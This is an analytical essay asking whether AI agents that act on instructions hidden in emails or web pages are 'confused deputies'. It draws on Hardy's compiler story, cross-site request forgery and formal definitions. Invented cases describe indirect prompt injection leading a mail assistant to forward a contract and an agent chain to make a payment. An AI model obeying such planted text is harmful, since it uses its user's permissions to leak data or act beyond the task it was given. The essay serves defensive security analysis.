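# Is an AI agent a confused deputy when it uses its user's permissions at another party's request?

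## AI agents, delegated permissions and requests from outsiders

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that holds permissions and uses them for a party who lacks them. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler, and security writers now apply it to AI agents, which are programs, built around a language model, that read mail, query databases or place orders for someone. Agents sometimes carry out instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email or a web page. Whether this makes them confused deputies depends on how the definition is read. On a narrow reading, a confused deputy must hold permissions that its user lacks, as Hardy's compiler did. On a broad reading, it is enough that a party without permission gets an act done through a program that has it. An agent that holds only the permissions its user gave it, and uses them on the instruction of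 someone who lacks them, is a confused deputy on the broad reading but not on the narrow one.

### How an agent acts

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes agents as systems that make decisions and act with limited human supervision. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, counts a system as an agent if it acts on decisions the model makes as it runs, which excludes chatbots that only return text.

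A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes, and writes software to run them. Anthropic's developer guide, *How tool use works*, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model outputs a structured request, for example "forward email" with a message number and an address. The software performs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then runs again. This normally repeats until the model produces an answer instead of another request. OpenAI documents the same arrangement for its own models.

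Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one turn of this loop as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)$$

Here $f$ is the model and $a_t$ is the action at step $t$. The model draws that action from a probability distribution, so the same inputs can produce different actions. The inputs are the user's prompt $p$, the record $Tr_{t-1}$ of all earlier actions and their results, and the memory $M_t$ that the agent keeps between sessions. If the agent opened an email at step 3, the text of that email is part of the record at step 4 and helps determine the next action. Permissions are not among the inputs. They come in afterwards, when the software attaches a credential to the request and sends it to a mail server or a database.

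### Whose credential the agent uses

The usual credential is a token issued under OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application access to an account without sharing the password. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes how the account owner consents, an authorisation server issues a token recording the consent, its scope and its duration, and the application presents the token to the service that holds the data. Booth and colleagues report that OAuth is also the primary method for authorising agents in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools.

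A scope typically covers a kind of operation, such as reading mail or sending it. A token with the sending scope lets its holder send any mail from the account, whether or not the user asked for it. An agent therefore has two limits, which can differ widely. Its delegated permissions are the access the user gave it, and its task scope is what the user asked it to do.

Developers give agents credentials in two main ways, and Microsoft offers both for agents on its platform. In one, the agent gets delegated permissions and acts for a user who has consented. In the crudest version, the agent replays the user's own token, and the service may be unable to tell the agent from the user. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a better method, the "on-behalf-of" token. The agent presents its own credential together with the user's token, and the authorisation server issues a new token with the user in one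 field and the agent in another. A service can then log both the user and the agent, but neither field identifies whoever wrote an email that led to the call.

In the other arrangement, the agent has its own account, much like the service accounts companies have long set up for backup jobs and payroll software, and an administrator grants its permissions. Microsoft describes autonomous agents of this type as working under their own identity, not as a user's delegate. South considers an extended form of the service account the most likely pattern in companies in the near term. Such an account may serve many people and can give the agent access to records that some of them are not allowed to see, so South recommends keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will receive its output. A hybrid agent alternates between independent work and work on a user's behalf.

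Some designs keep credentials in a vault and give the calling program only an opaque handle. This makes the credentials harder to steal but does less to prevent misuse, because a program with the handle can still have them applied to the wrong request.

### Access control lists, capabilities and ambient authority

Three older terms describe how a system decides whether to allow a request. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains them with a table that has a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. Each cell lists the kinds of access allowed.

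An access control list is one column of that table, stored with the resource. A file's list, for example, contains everyone who may read or write the file. When a program requests the file by name, the system checks whether the account the program runs under is on the list. Designation, the choice of which object to act on, is therefore separate from permission. Even people who may not open a file can name it.

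A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and permits its use. A program needs the reference to use the object, but it doesn't need an entry on an access list. Miller and colleagues note that an open file handle in Unix comes close to being a capability, although Unix still relies on an access list to control how programs pass these handles to each other.

Ambient authority is authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Miller and colleagues picture a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself if the person walking up to it is on the approved list. Opening a file by name in Unix works this way, since the program presents no credential with the request, which either succeeds or fails. From the model's side, an agent's tool call often works the same way. The request contains a message number and an address, and the software attaches the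 user's token regardless of how that address got into the conversation.

### One stream of text

How an address gets into the conversation matters because the model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That sequence includes the developer's instructions, the user's request, the emails and the model's own earlier output. Developers mark off the parts with tags for roles such as "user" and "tool". *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended rule that a model may use text under the tool tag as information but must never follow it as a command. Models follow this rule imperfectly. Ye and colleagues found that a model infers who wrote a passage largely from how the passage sounds, so it can treat a command written in the style of a user as if it came from the user, even under the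 tool tag.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, trace the difficulty to the first step of processing. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, and it uses the same conversion for trusted and untrusted text. The word "send" becomes the same numbers whether the user typed it or a stranger did. Suppose a test looks at one such internal representation and has to guess whether it came from a trusted source, with both answers equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate that any test can reach is

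$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - TV)$$

where $TV$ measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie, from 0 when they have identical distributions to 1 when they do not overlap at all. At a distance of 0.9 the best possible test still errs 5% of the time.

The overlap is immediate for single words, since trusted and untrusted text share a vocabulary. Pant and colleagues assume, rather than derive, an overlap for the representations deeper in the model, which take context into account. That assumption is reasonable given how often attacks succeed, but the result depends heavily on it. The result also concerns only perfect prevention inside the model. Pant and colleagues exclude systems that process the two kinds of text in separate encoders, that structurally block untrusted text from influencing control decisions, or that use a program outside the model to decide which tool calls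 may run.

Attackers used to exploit a similar problem in databases by typing database commands into web forms. Programmers largely solved it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never runs a visitor's input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that language models offer no such guarantee, because they work only by predicting the next token.

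Indirect prompt injection exploits this. An attacker with no access to the agent places text in material the agent will read, and the agent follows it as an instruction. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate for interview. The name comes from *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). Earlier work on hostile prompts had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues showed attacks through retrieved text on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools, and they also listed as targets personal assistants that read mail, reach private data and send messages. The problem has persisted through several generations of models. In tests for *INFUSE*, a benchmark published in October 2026, a language model judge counted an average of 19.6% of attack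 runs as compromised, and newer models were not consistently more robust.

Outside text can also contain instructions that an agent ought to follow. If a recipe on a website says to bake at 350°F, a user who wants dinner wants the agent to follow that instruction. Siu and colleagues use this example to argue that a text's wording and origin are not enough to identify an attack. One also has to know what the user asked for and who had the authority to ask.

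### Five cases

Five invented cases vary those facts one or two at a time. In each, the deputy is the program, and the principal is the person or organisation that the program acts for and whose permissions it may use.

In case 1, Ana has given her mail assistant a token to read and send her mail, and she asks it to summarise her inbox. One message is from Mallory, an outside party, meaning someone whose text reaches the agent but whom Ana has not authorised to direct it. The message contains an instruction to forward a contract to Mallory's address, and the assistant forwards it.

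In Case 2, a company's HR assistant runs under its own service account, which can read everyone's salaries. An employee who has logged in properly and may use the assistant, but may not see those salaries, types a request for them directly into the assistant. No planted text is involved, and the assistant returns the salaries.

In case 3, Ben emails Ana to ask for the contract, and Ana tells her assistant to do what the email asks. The assistant sends Ben the contract. As in case 1, the details come from somebody else's email, and the tool call could be identical apart from the address. The difference is Ana's endorsement, her deliberate decision to let another party's input determine the action. She may not have read the email closely before deciding.

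In case 4, Ana again asks only for a summary. A message in the inbox mentions that a deal closes on Friday, and the assistant forwards the contract to the other side's lawyer, although nobody suggested it. Siu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a cooking agent ordering ingredients adds a skillet to the cart because the recipe recommends a certain brand of pan. The website's text influenced the purchase but contained no instruction to make it. Cases 1 and 4 can be hard to tell apart in practice, since a message may hint at an action instead of ordering it.

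In Case 5, the assistant holds Ana's mail token and a company database account that an administrator set up. Ana asks for a summary of her inbox, and Mallory's message leads the assistant to pull customer records from the database. Ana may or may not be able to read those records under her own login. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar but longer chain. A user lets an agent summarise invoices from an inbox, an untrusted message requests a payment, and the agent forwards the request to a finance agent without the read-only limit. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The service at the end of the chain can check who is calling but cannot determine that an email caused the call.

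| Case | Principal | Deputy | Whose permission the deputy uses | Who directed the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Ana's mail assistant | Ana's, through her mail token | Mallory |
| 2 | The company | The HR assistant | The company's, through the service account | The employee |
| 3 | Ana | Ana's mail assistant | Ana's, through her mail token | Ana, who endorsed Ben's request |
| 4 | Ana | Ana's mail assistant | Ana's, through her mail token | Nobody |
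| 5 | Ana for the mail, the company for the database | The assistant with both credentials | The company's, through the database account | Mallory |

Case 1 is the most awkward of these cases for anyone who thinks security is a matter of checking permissions. Ana was entitled to read and send her own mail, and she knowingly let the assistant do both. Her token was genuine and had not expired, and Mallory was free to write to her. When the assistant asked the mail server to forward the contract, the server checked the token against Ana's mailbox and correctly found that its holder could send the message. Something still went wrong, even though Ana had validly given every permission the assistant used.

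## The original definition and the capability literature

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), the article that named the problem, is the obvious place to look for guidance on case 1. It tells a "nearly true" story about events some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which rented out time on shared computers.

### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Customers ran it on their own code and could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's staff had also set the compiler up to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in SYSX called STAT. The file's name was built into the compiler. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory.

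SYSX also held BILL, the file with the company's billing records. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system opened it because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considered and rejected the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but that directory name did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse only BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to change the compiler each time a new one appeared.

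In Hardy's account, the output code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff added the licence, although nobody had changed the code. To notice this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Changing the operating system's rules did not solve the problem either. Each new clause that let programs open more files created holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke legitimate ones. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

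He writes that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources" and is therefore a confused deputy. It has the permissions of the customer who runs it, and the licence adds Tymshare's. The compiler was supposed to use the licence to write statistics and the customer's permissions to write debugging output, but it had no way to specify which of the two a request to the operating system relied on.

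Tymshare's engineers first added a system call, a request to the operating system, that let a program "switch hats" and choose which of its two authorities to use. If the program chose the customer's authority, an attempt to open BILL would fail, as it should. This helped only for a while, because some applications needed more than two authorities, and programs also had kinds of authority that did not concern files.

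Hardy's preferred solution was capabilities. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would hand over a capability for the output file instead of typing a name. A customer without a capability for BILL could not hand one to the compiler. The compiler would need no file names and no extra checks.

### Counting the sources of authority in case 1

Ana's assistant has only one source of authority, her token. Mallory's email supplied an instruction and an address but no permission, and nobody had given the assistant permissions of its own. Tymshare's extra system call for choosing between authorities would not have helped Ana, because the assistant has only one to choose. If it had told the mail server that it was opening the contract on Ana's authority, the server would have allowed this, since Ana may open her own contract. By contrast, when Hardy's compiler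 specifies that it is opening BILL on its user's authority, the request fails and the billing records survive.

Case 2 is closer to Hardy's story, because the employee gets the HR assistant to use the company's permissions. But the compiler had both the customer's permissions and Tymshare's, while an assistant on a service account may have only the company's. So the narrow reading, which Siu and colleagues define formally, also differs slightly from Hardy's diagnosis. It still involves a customer who gains access to something off limits, but it doesn't require the program to have two sources of authority.

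Hardy mentions another problem that seems to fit case 1 better. When a customer runs a program, it gets the customer's permissions, and he remarks in passing that this is also "the tool of Trojan horses", which he calls the companion problem in systems built on access lists. A Trojan horse is a program that someone runs for one purpose, but that uses their permissions for another person's purpose. For example, a game might secretly copy the player's files to its author. The game needs no source of authority beyond the player's permissions.

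Case 1 closely resembles a Trojan horse attack. Ana ran a program and lent it her permissions, the program used them for Mallory, and the mail server received the request under Ana's identity alone. The main difference is that the attacker writes a Trojan horse, or at least tampers with it, whereas Mallory wrote no part of the assistant and its developer meant Ana no harm.

One can answer that Mallory's email became a sort of program once the model read it. Karp (2025), in *Capabilities and prompt injection*, a thread on a capability-security mailing list, complains that language models mix the data path with the control path. If text in the data path can steer the agent, the email is the Trojan horse and the assistant is the machine it runs on. This is a fair description of what happens, but it stretches the meaning of "Trojan horse" about as far as the opposing view stretches that of "confused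 deputy".

The choice of label affects which defense people try. Someone worried about Trojan horses will try to lend programs fewer permissions, while someone worried about confused deputies will try to make programs state whose permission they are using. In case 1, the program would truthfully state that it is using Ana's.

### The browser as a confused deputy

A serious objection to counting sources of authority this way is that security writers have applied Hardy's term to web browsers for more than two decades, in attacks where the browser uses only its user's login.

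Suppose Ana logs in to her bank. The bank's site gives her browser a cookie, a piece of data that the browser returns with each request to the bank so that she doesn't have to type her password again. In another tab she opens a page that Mallory controls. The page contains a form addressed to the bank's transfer service, with Mallory's account and an amount filled in, and a script that submits the form as soon as the page loads. The browser sends the form to the bank with Ana's cookie, as it does with any request to that site. The cookie matches a valid login, so the bank makes the payment.

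This is cross-site request forgery. *Cross-Site Request Forgery*, a 2025 guide for web developers, defines it as a confused deputy attack that uses the ambient authority of the user's cookies. The attack works without Mallory learning what the cookie contains. As in case 1, the only permission used is Ana's, and it is valid.

The attack became widely known in May 2000 and almost immediately had two names. The developers of Zope, a system for running websites, had found that a page could make a visitor's browser delete the visitor's own web server if the visitor had logged in to the server's control panel earlier in the session. They tested this on real server software. Zope's *ClientSideTrojan*, their page describing the attack, classes it as a Trojan horse. Corbet (2000), in *The trouble with redirects*, explained the danger to a wider readership using the example of a link in a comment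 section that makes each visitor's stockbroker buy 500 shares. On the same day, 9 May, Sitaker (2000), in *"ClientSideTrojan" bug*, told a security mailing list that Zope and many other web systems had "a confused-deputy problem".

People who understood the attack well could classify it either way. Hardy's two-source test would have favoured the Zope developers, but the term came to be used the other way. In 2009, Miller gave the people writing a web standard a reading list on confused deputies that included Hardy's article, an early message by Sitaker and later papers about browsers.

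Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!*, an essay on a website about capability security, argues that the browser does fit Hardy's description. The browser works for the user, with the user's passwords, and also for the websites whose pages it displays. It can't indicate whether the user or a page prompted a given request. The browser therefore has two masters, but it is less clear that it has authority from both, since the visited page supplies neither the permission that does the damage nor another that the browser should have used for the transfer.

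The Waterken essay also treats clickjacking as a confused deputy attack. Mallory's page places a game beneath a transparent frame, which loads a page from another site, such as the one with the button that turns on Ana's webcam. Ana tries to click on the game, but her click lands on the invisible button above it. In a cruder version without the transparent frame, Mallory gets Ana to click rapidly in a game and, just before one of the clicks, sends her browser to the page with the dangerous button. In both versions, Ana's browser automatically sends her cookie with the request that loads the page. The essay proposes putting an unguessable secret in the page's address so that Mallory could not load it.

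Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues argue instead, in *Clickjacking*, that the root cause is the attacker showing the user a sensitive button out of context. This is plausible, because in clickjacking Ana does press the button, and she is the one who misunderstands what is happening. Clickjacking is therefore a weaker precedent for case 1 than request forgery, where the user only opens a page.

### Access lists with three parties

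In *ACLs Don't* (2009), Tyler Close, an engineer who campaigned for capabilities on the web, gives a general reason for these attacks. He argues that access control lists cannot make correct decisions once an interaction involves more than two principals, by which he means parties with permissions of their own, because the necessary information gets lost as messages pass from one party to the next. The list shows whether the last sender may do something, but not who chose the object.

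In a June 2009 message to a web standards mailing list, Close (2009) worked through an example with a photo site, a printing site and a storage service that both sites use.

1. The photo site asks the printing site to start a print job.
2. The printing site creates a file at the storage service, gives the photo site permission to write to it, and replies with the file's address.
3. The photo site asks the storage service to copy a photo to that address.

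Now suppose the printing site is dishonest and replies in step 2 with the address of another photo, one that belongs to the photo site. The request in step 3 looks the same as before. The storage service checks who sent it, finds that the photo site may write to that address, and overwrites the user's picture.

Ian Hickson, in the discussion, thought the photo site was simply trusting hostile input by letting a stranger supply an address among its own files. Close asked in response what check the site should have made, given that both sites legitimately store files with the same service. His question resembles Hardy's about the compiler, and it's hard to see how to answer it in general without finding out whose permission goes with the address.

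This example fits Hardy's diagnosis, since the photo site has permission for its own pictures and separate permission from the printing site for the print file. A later example from Close is more like Ana's situation. Barth (2010), who had published his own definition of request forgery, objected that Close was using the term too loosely. Barth used it for attacks that disrupt a user's session with a website by injecting requests through the browser. Close (2010) agreed that he should have written "CSRF-like", by which he meant a confused deputy attack, and described a program that copies a file held by a storage service by reading from one address and writing to another. A dishonest storage service could replace the address to read from with the address of a private document that the program may read but the service may not. The program would then fetch the document and deliver it to the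 service.

This is almost the same as case 1, with the document in place of Ana's contract and the storage service in place of Mallory. In both, a legitimate program reads something with valid permission and passes it to a party who could not have read it. The one difference is that the program's user had asked for a copy and only the address was false, while Ana asked for a summary and the whole operation came from Mallory's email.

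Close's general explanation also fits case 1, which involves three parties: Ana, the assistant and Mallory. The mail server checks only the token, and the request it receives to forward the contract contains no record that the idea was Mallory's.

### From browsers to agents that read text

Some recent writers on agents apply the comparison with little adjustment. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), a paper on coding agents, treats the person who installed the agent and whatever page or tool description the agent last retrieved as Hardy's two masters. The comparison fits the source of the agent's instructions but not the source of its permissions, because Hardy's compiler "carries some authority from each" of its masters, in words the paper itself quotes, while a retrieved web page gives the agent no authority.

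Browsers and agents also differ in whether they are supposed to follow an outsider's instructions. A browser is supposed to do what a page's code tells it, such as loading images from other sites, following redirects and submitting forms. In request forgery, its only mistake is adding Ana's cookie to a request she did not start. A mail assistant that Ana has asked for a summary is not supposed to carry out Mallory's instructions at all. In that respect, a malicious web page is more like Tymshare's customer than Mallory is, because the customer was entitled to run the compiler and tell it where to write.

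*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* still considers the confused deputy the clearest way to understand authorisation failures in agents, but lists three differences from the operating-system case. First, an agent's decisions depend on its prompt and involve chance. Second, authority passes through people, operators, software and other agents, while Hardy's example had one program and one operating system. Third, the hostile request arrives inside a document or an email, whereas the compiler received its file name through a channel meant for file names.

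*Silent Egress* (2026), a paper on web content that makes agents leak data, describes another departure. It argues that the uncertainty in the classic cases was about which principal the deputy was serving, while with an agent it is about what the principal intended. This difference may be less novel than it seems.

The Zope developers pointed out in 2000 that the web could check who a user was and what the user was allowed to do, but not whether the user intended to make a given request.

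The larger difference from the browser is in the defences. Browsers now send a short label with each request, showing whether it came from one of the receiving site's own pages, from another site's page, or directly from the user, for instance through a bookmark. According to *Cross-Site Request Forgery*, all major browsers have done this since 2023, and it is now the recommended protection. The bank can refuse transfers triggered by another site's page because the browser can always identify which page contained the form. A language model receives Ana's request and Mallory's email in a single sequence, and the resulting tool call carries no such label. Software around the model can try to add one through provenance tracking, but it then has to trace each input's influence through the model itself.

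In an older defence, the site puts a long random number in each genuine form and rejects any form that comes back without it. This works because Mallory cannot guess the number. A contributor to the Zope page suggested a version in 2000. An email to an assistant needs no secrets, because Mallory can write "the latest contract" and the assistant will look up the message number itself. *Silent Egress* similarly notes that an attacker can steer a model without knowing the format of the request it will produce.

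One piece of advice from the browser years does carry over, which is that a permission should cover one named resource. In December 2009 Close quoted a draft standard that warned against permissions such as "apply delete permission to any identifier in this request", because an attacker may have supplied the identifier. A token that lets an assistant send any mail to any address is the kind of permission the draft warned against.

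### Designation, permission and purpose

Miller and colleagues tried to state what the attacks have in common. In their simpler version of Hardy's story, Tymshare lets the compiler write to BILL because recording charges is part of its job, and the customer then names BILL as the debugging file. The compiler has the right to write to the file, but it uses that right "for the wrong purpose". This also describes case 1 well, since the assistant had the right to send Ana's mail but used it for something other than what she wanted.

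The paper's formal definition is stricter. It defines a deputy as a program that must manage authorities from multiple sources, and a confused deputy as one that somebody has manipulated into using its authority inappropriately. Ana's assistant has a single token, so it isn't even a deputy by this definition. Yet a page later the paper explains the compiler's failure differently, as a case where one party gives the authorisation and another designates the resource. Ana gave the authorisation and Mallory designated the contract, so the explanation covers case 1 although the definition leaves it out. The paper was written many years before language-model agents existed, when there was no reason to notice the gap.

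Miller and colleagues connect the confused deputy problem to two properties of a system. A program with ambient authority cannot match a permission to a purpose. Removing ambient authority makes a safe deputy possible but does not guarantee one. They compare permissions to keys, and suggest that a careful program would label each key with its purpose when it received the key. A program that tries every key until one opens the door is vulnerable again, even if it could have told the keys apart.

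The stronger property is that nobody can designate a resource without also handing over permission to use it. A malicious party then cannot name a resource it has no access to. In such a system, Mallory could not ask for the contract because Mallory has no reference to it. But this protection holds only if references are the sole way to designate resources, and people can describe a resource to an agent in ordinary language.

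### Karp's test and Miller's warning sign

In July 2026, capability researchers were still arguing about whether capability systems rule out confused deputies. Alan Karp, who had worked on such systems at HP Labs, asked in another mailing-list thread, *Confused deputy*, whether anyone had proved that they do (Karp, 2026). William Leslie answered that a confused deputy can still occur, for example when a program puts its capabilities in a table and lets its client pick one. If the program instead uses only a capability that the client has provided, the client must already have had the authority.

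Leslie's table fairly represents an agent with a list of tools. Even if each tool were a proper capability, the text the agent reads would influence which one it uses and on what. Replacing Ana's token with capabilities would therefore not protect her unless the assistant received fewer of them or something outside the model checked the choice.

Another participant, Douglas Crockford, offered the example of a deputy that hands over its private key because a stranger asks for it. Karp replied that this was a different kind of failure, since a confused deputy "uses its permissions on a resource designated by somebody else". Case 1 meets this test because the assistant used its permissions on a contract that Mallory had picked out. But so does case 3, where Ben picked out the contract and Ana told the assistant to do as he asked. Taken literally, the test would count many ordinary acts of help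 as the work of a confused deputy. Miller had called an earlier short test of Karp's a great heuristic for finding confused deputies but not a definition of them, and the same seems true of this one.

Miller wrote in the 2026 thread that the attack, "despite the name, has nothing to do with confusing the deputy". Tymshare's compiler wrote its output to the file the customer had named, as it was designed to, and was not mistaken about anything. A language model can be mistaken, for example about who wrote a passage. Britain's cyber agency draws on this ordinary sense of confusion, which Miller excludes, when it calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

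He also gave a rule of thumb that a deputy is probably safe from the attack if it does not engage in rights amplification. Rights amplification means that a program combines two things to get access that neither would give alone. In the standard example, a capability is sealed in a box that anyone may carry, but only someone with the matching unsealer can open the box and use the capability.

Karp (2019) began a long thread, *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability*, that shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the customer gives the compiler a sealed box instead of a file name. The box contains permission to write to BILL, and the customer cannot open it. If the compiler can, the customer has chosen an authority for the compiler to use that the customer could not have used directly. Karp thought a compiler that accepted a box in place of a file name would simply have a bug. Other participants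 agreed that the worst habit was to keep several unsealers and try each until one opened the box.

In that thread, Christopher Lemmer Webber gave an example that looks a lot like an agent. A blog's owner likes a bot that rewrites posts in silly capital letters, and gives it permission to read and comment on every post, including private ones. Anyone may point the bot at a post and receive a copy of the result, so a stranger points it at a private post and gets the text. Webber considered this clearly a confused deputy attack, and the bot's access to the blog came entirely from the owner. However, the stranger was an accepted user of the bot, as the employee in case 2 is of the HR assistant, whereas nobody had made Mallory a user of Ana's agent.

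In case 1, Mallory's description of the contract corresponds to the sealed box, because it identifies something Mallory cannot open, and Ana's token corresponds to the unsealer. The software attaches her token to every tool call, so it opens whatever the model passes to it. By Miller's rule, this design is a concern whether or not we call the result a confused deputy.

### Who made the request

Karp's 2019 test shows where the disagreement about case 1 lies. In the test, Alice asks Bob's service to do something and names Carol's service in the request. Karp wrote that there is a confused deputy vulnerability if Bob cannot call Carol's service with Alice's permissions.

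Ana's assistant passes the test if Ana is Alice, because it calls the mail server with her permissions, but fails if Mallory is Alice, because it has none of Mallory's permissions to use. We cannot use the test to determine which of them made the request. Karp expected designers to answer him by having Bob log in as Alice, which is roughly what Ana's assistant does. He called this a gross violation of the principle of least authority, the rule that a program should have no more access than its job requires.

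Leslie proposed a fuller account in the same thread, with four conditions: (1) the invoker designates a protected resource in a request to a service; (2) the service performs a protected operation on it; (3) the invoker would not have been allowed to perform that operation directly; and (4) the purpose of the call was not to give the invoker limited access to the resource. The fourth condition excludes services that exist only to give people restricted access to something. It also separates case 1 from case 3, since Ana wanted Ben to have the contract.

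The table applies three of these tests to the five cases.

| Case | The program has authority from two sources | It uses its permissions on something another party designated | It meets Leslie's four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mallory's email gets the contract forwarded | No | Yes | Yes, if Mallory counts as the invoker |
| 2. An employee asks for salaries | Only if the employee's own login counts | Yes | Yes |
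| 3. Ana endorses Ben's request | No | Yes | No |
| 4. The assistant acts on a hint | No | No | No |
| 5. Mallory's email reaches the company database | Yes | Yes | Yes, if Mallory counts as the invoker |

Case 4 fails every test because nobody designated the contract. Case 5 passes Hardy's test more clearly than case 2 does, because the assistant actually carries credentials from both Ana and the company.

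Leslie added an example relevant to whether Mallory can be an invoker. Unix has a setting that makes a program load extra code as it starts. If an attacker uses it to load their own code into a privileged program, the code runs with an administrator's powers, although the attacker could always have run it without them. Leslie thought this was a confused deputy, while admitting that the only strange things about it were where the code ran and what the program's author had intended. An injected email is similar, because Mallory may write whatever she likes and the harm comes from where the text ends up.

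### What the defining texts can settle

Ana's assistant is not a confused deputy in the sense Hardy gave the term in his 1988 article. But the later texts show that specialists had extended the term to programs with a single credential by 2000, long before anyone applied it to agents, so the broad reading is not a recent misunderstanding.

Extending the term to browsers was useful because it drew attention to the cookies they send automatically, and removing or supplementing those cookies worked as a defence. Whether the term is as useful for agents depends on how agents behave and which controls stop the attacks, which a definition can't settle. Stretching a term can also make it less precise. In the 2025 thread on prompt injection, Miller commented on a proposed defence whose "capabilities" were tags recording where data came from and who may read it. He wrote that they did not sound even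 vaguely like the object references he works with. He had coined "ocap", for object capability, because people had already stretched "capability" "into meaninglessness".

Kevin Reid raised a further difficulty in the 2019–2020 thread. In an online classroom where only the teacher can silence people, a pupil falsely reports a classmate for being disruptive, and the teacher silences the classmate. Reid called the teacher a confused deputy "of the ordinary human type". He argued that calling the mistake a security bug in the formal sense would require a specification of what the teacher is supposed to do, which can't exist because the job calls for judgement. Ana's request for a summary comes fairly close to a specification, and forwarding a contract plainly falls outside it. If she had asked the assistant to deal with her email as it saw fit, it would be much harder to say which of its actions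 were errors.

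## Formal definitions applied to injected agents

Two formal definitions of the confused deputy lead to opposite conclusions about case 1. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) ask whether an outsider can use a program to change something the outsider may not change directly. Mallory's email is a confused deputy attack by their definition. Siu and colleagues ask whether the agent has a permission that the logged-in user lacks. Ana may send her own contract, so the email is not a confused deputy attack under Siu and colleagues' definition.

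### Influence without permission

Rajani and colleagues use a very small programming language in which a program is a list of steps. Each step runs with the permissions of one principal, which may be a person or a piece of code. Every memory location has an owner, and a step may write to a location only if its principal ranks at least as high as the owner. The attacker may put any code in one slot of the list, but that code runs with only the attacker's permissions. The locations the attacker wants to change form the "attacker's interest set", or $AIS$.

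Let $E[c](r)$ be the value in location $r$ after the whole program has run with the attacker's code $c$ in the slot. Let $A[c](r)$ be the value there if the attacker's code runs alone from the same starting memory. In slightly simplified notation, the program is free of confused deputy attacks if

$$\forall c\;\forall r \in AIS:\quad \big(\forall c'\; E[c'](r) = E[c](r)\big)\;\lor\;\big(\exists c''\; A[c''](r) = E[c](r)\big)$$

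In words, for any code the attacker might write and any location the attacker wants to change, either the location ends up with the same value whatever the attacker does, or the attacker could have written its final value directly. In the first case there is no attack, and in the second the attacker did not need a deputy.

The paper's introduction, much like Hardy, describes a deputy as a component that can act both on its own authority and on an adversary's. The formal definition drops this requirement. It applies regardless of where the program's permissions came from, so a program with a single source of authority can fail it.

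### Case 1 under the definition

In the case of Ana's assistant, the location is Ana's outgoing mail, and Mallory's "code" is the text of her email, which she, like anyone, is allowed to send to Ana's inbox. The text she sent caused a message with the contract attached to appear in Ana's outgoing mail. If she had written only "see you on Friday", nothing new would have appeared there, so Mallory has control over the outgoing mail. She also could not have written the message there directly, since nothing she does from her own account puts a message in Ana's outgoing mail. Both conditions are therefore met, and case 1 is a confused deputy attack.

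Every permission check still works. Rajani and colleagues prove that in their language, neither access control nor capabilities let a step write to a location that its principal may not write to. The mail server in case 1 makes the same kind of correct decision. Rajani and colleagues' definition also considers who influenced the write, which the server does not check.

An agent fits the formal model imperfectly. The small language is deterministic, so any difference between two runs must come from the attacker. A language model may act differently in two runs with the same email, so one would have to compare the probabilities of the outcomes instead.

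A bigger limitation is that the model covers writes but not reads. Rajani and colleagues acknowledge that permission to read matters in practice, but they let any step read whatever it has a read reference for. Yet Ana presumably minds most that Mallory now has the contract. Suppose we choose Mallory's inbox, where the contract arrives, as the location. Mallory controls what arrives there, but she may also write to it herself, and some program she could run would write exactly the same words, even if she could only hit on them by luck. Under the definition, the existence of such a program is enough to rule out an attack. The definition therefore counts the message sent in Ana's name as an attack, but not the leak.

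For the same reason, disclosing the salaries in case 2 is not an attack under the definition. The HR assistant displays them on the employee's screen, where the employee could in principle have typed the same figures. Getting the assistant to change a salary would be an attack.

### Endorsed steps

Without an exception, the definition would rule out a lot of useful software. A customer of Hardy's compiler may not write to the billing file, but should be able to affect it, because a longer program costs more to compile. Rajani and colleagues therefore let a principal endorse a step to express that it is willing to act on somebody else's behalf in that step. The revised definition applies the test only to unbroken runs of unendorsed steps. In their version of the compiler, they endorse the step that calculates the bill but not the step that writes the output file, so a customer who names the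 billing file as the output file still counts as an attacker.

Without this exception, Ben's request in Case 3 would count as an attack, because his email changes what Ana's account sends and he is not allowed to send mail from it. Ana endorsed the request by deciding to do what he asked, so it does not meet the definition.

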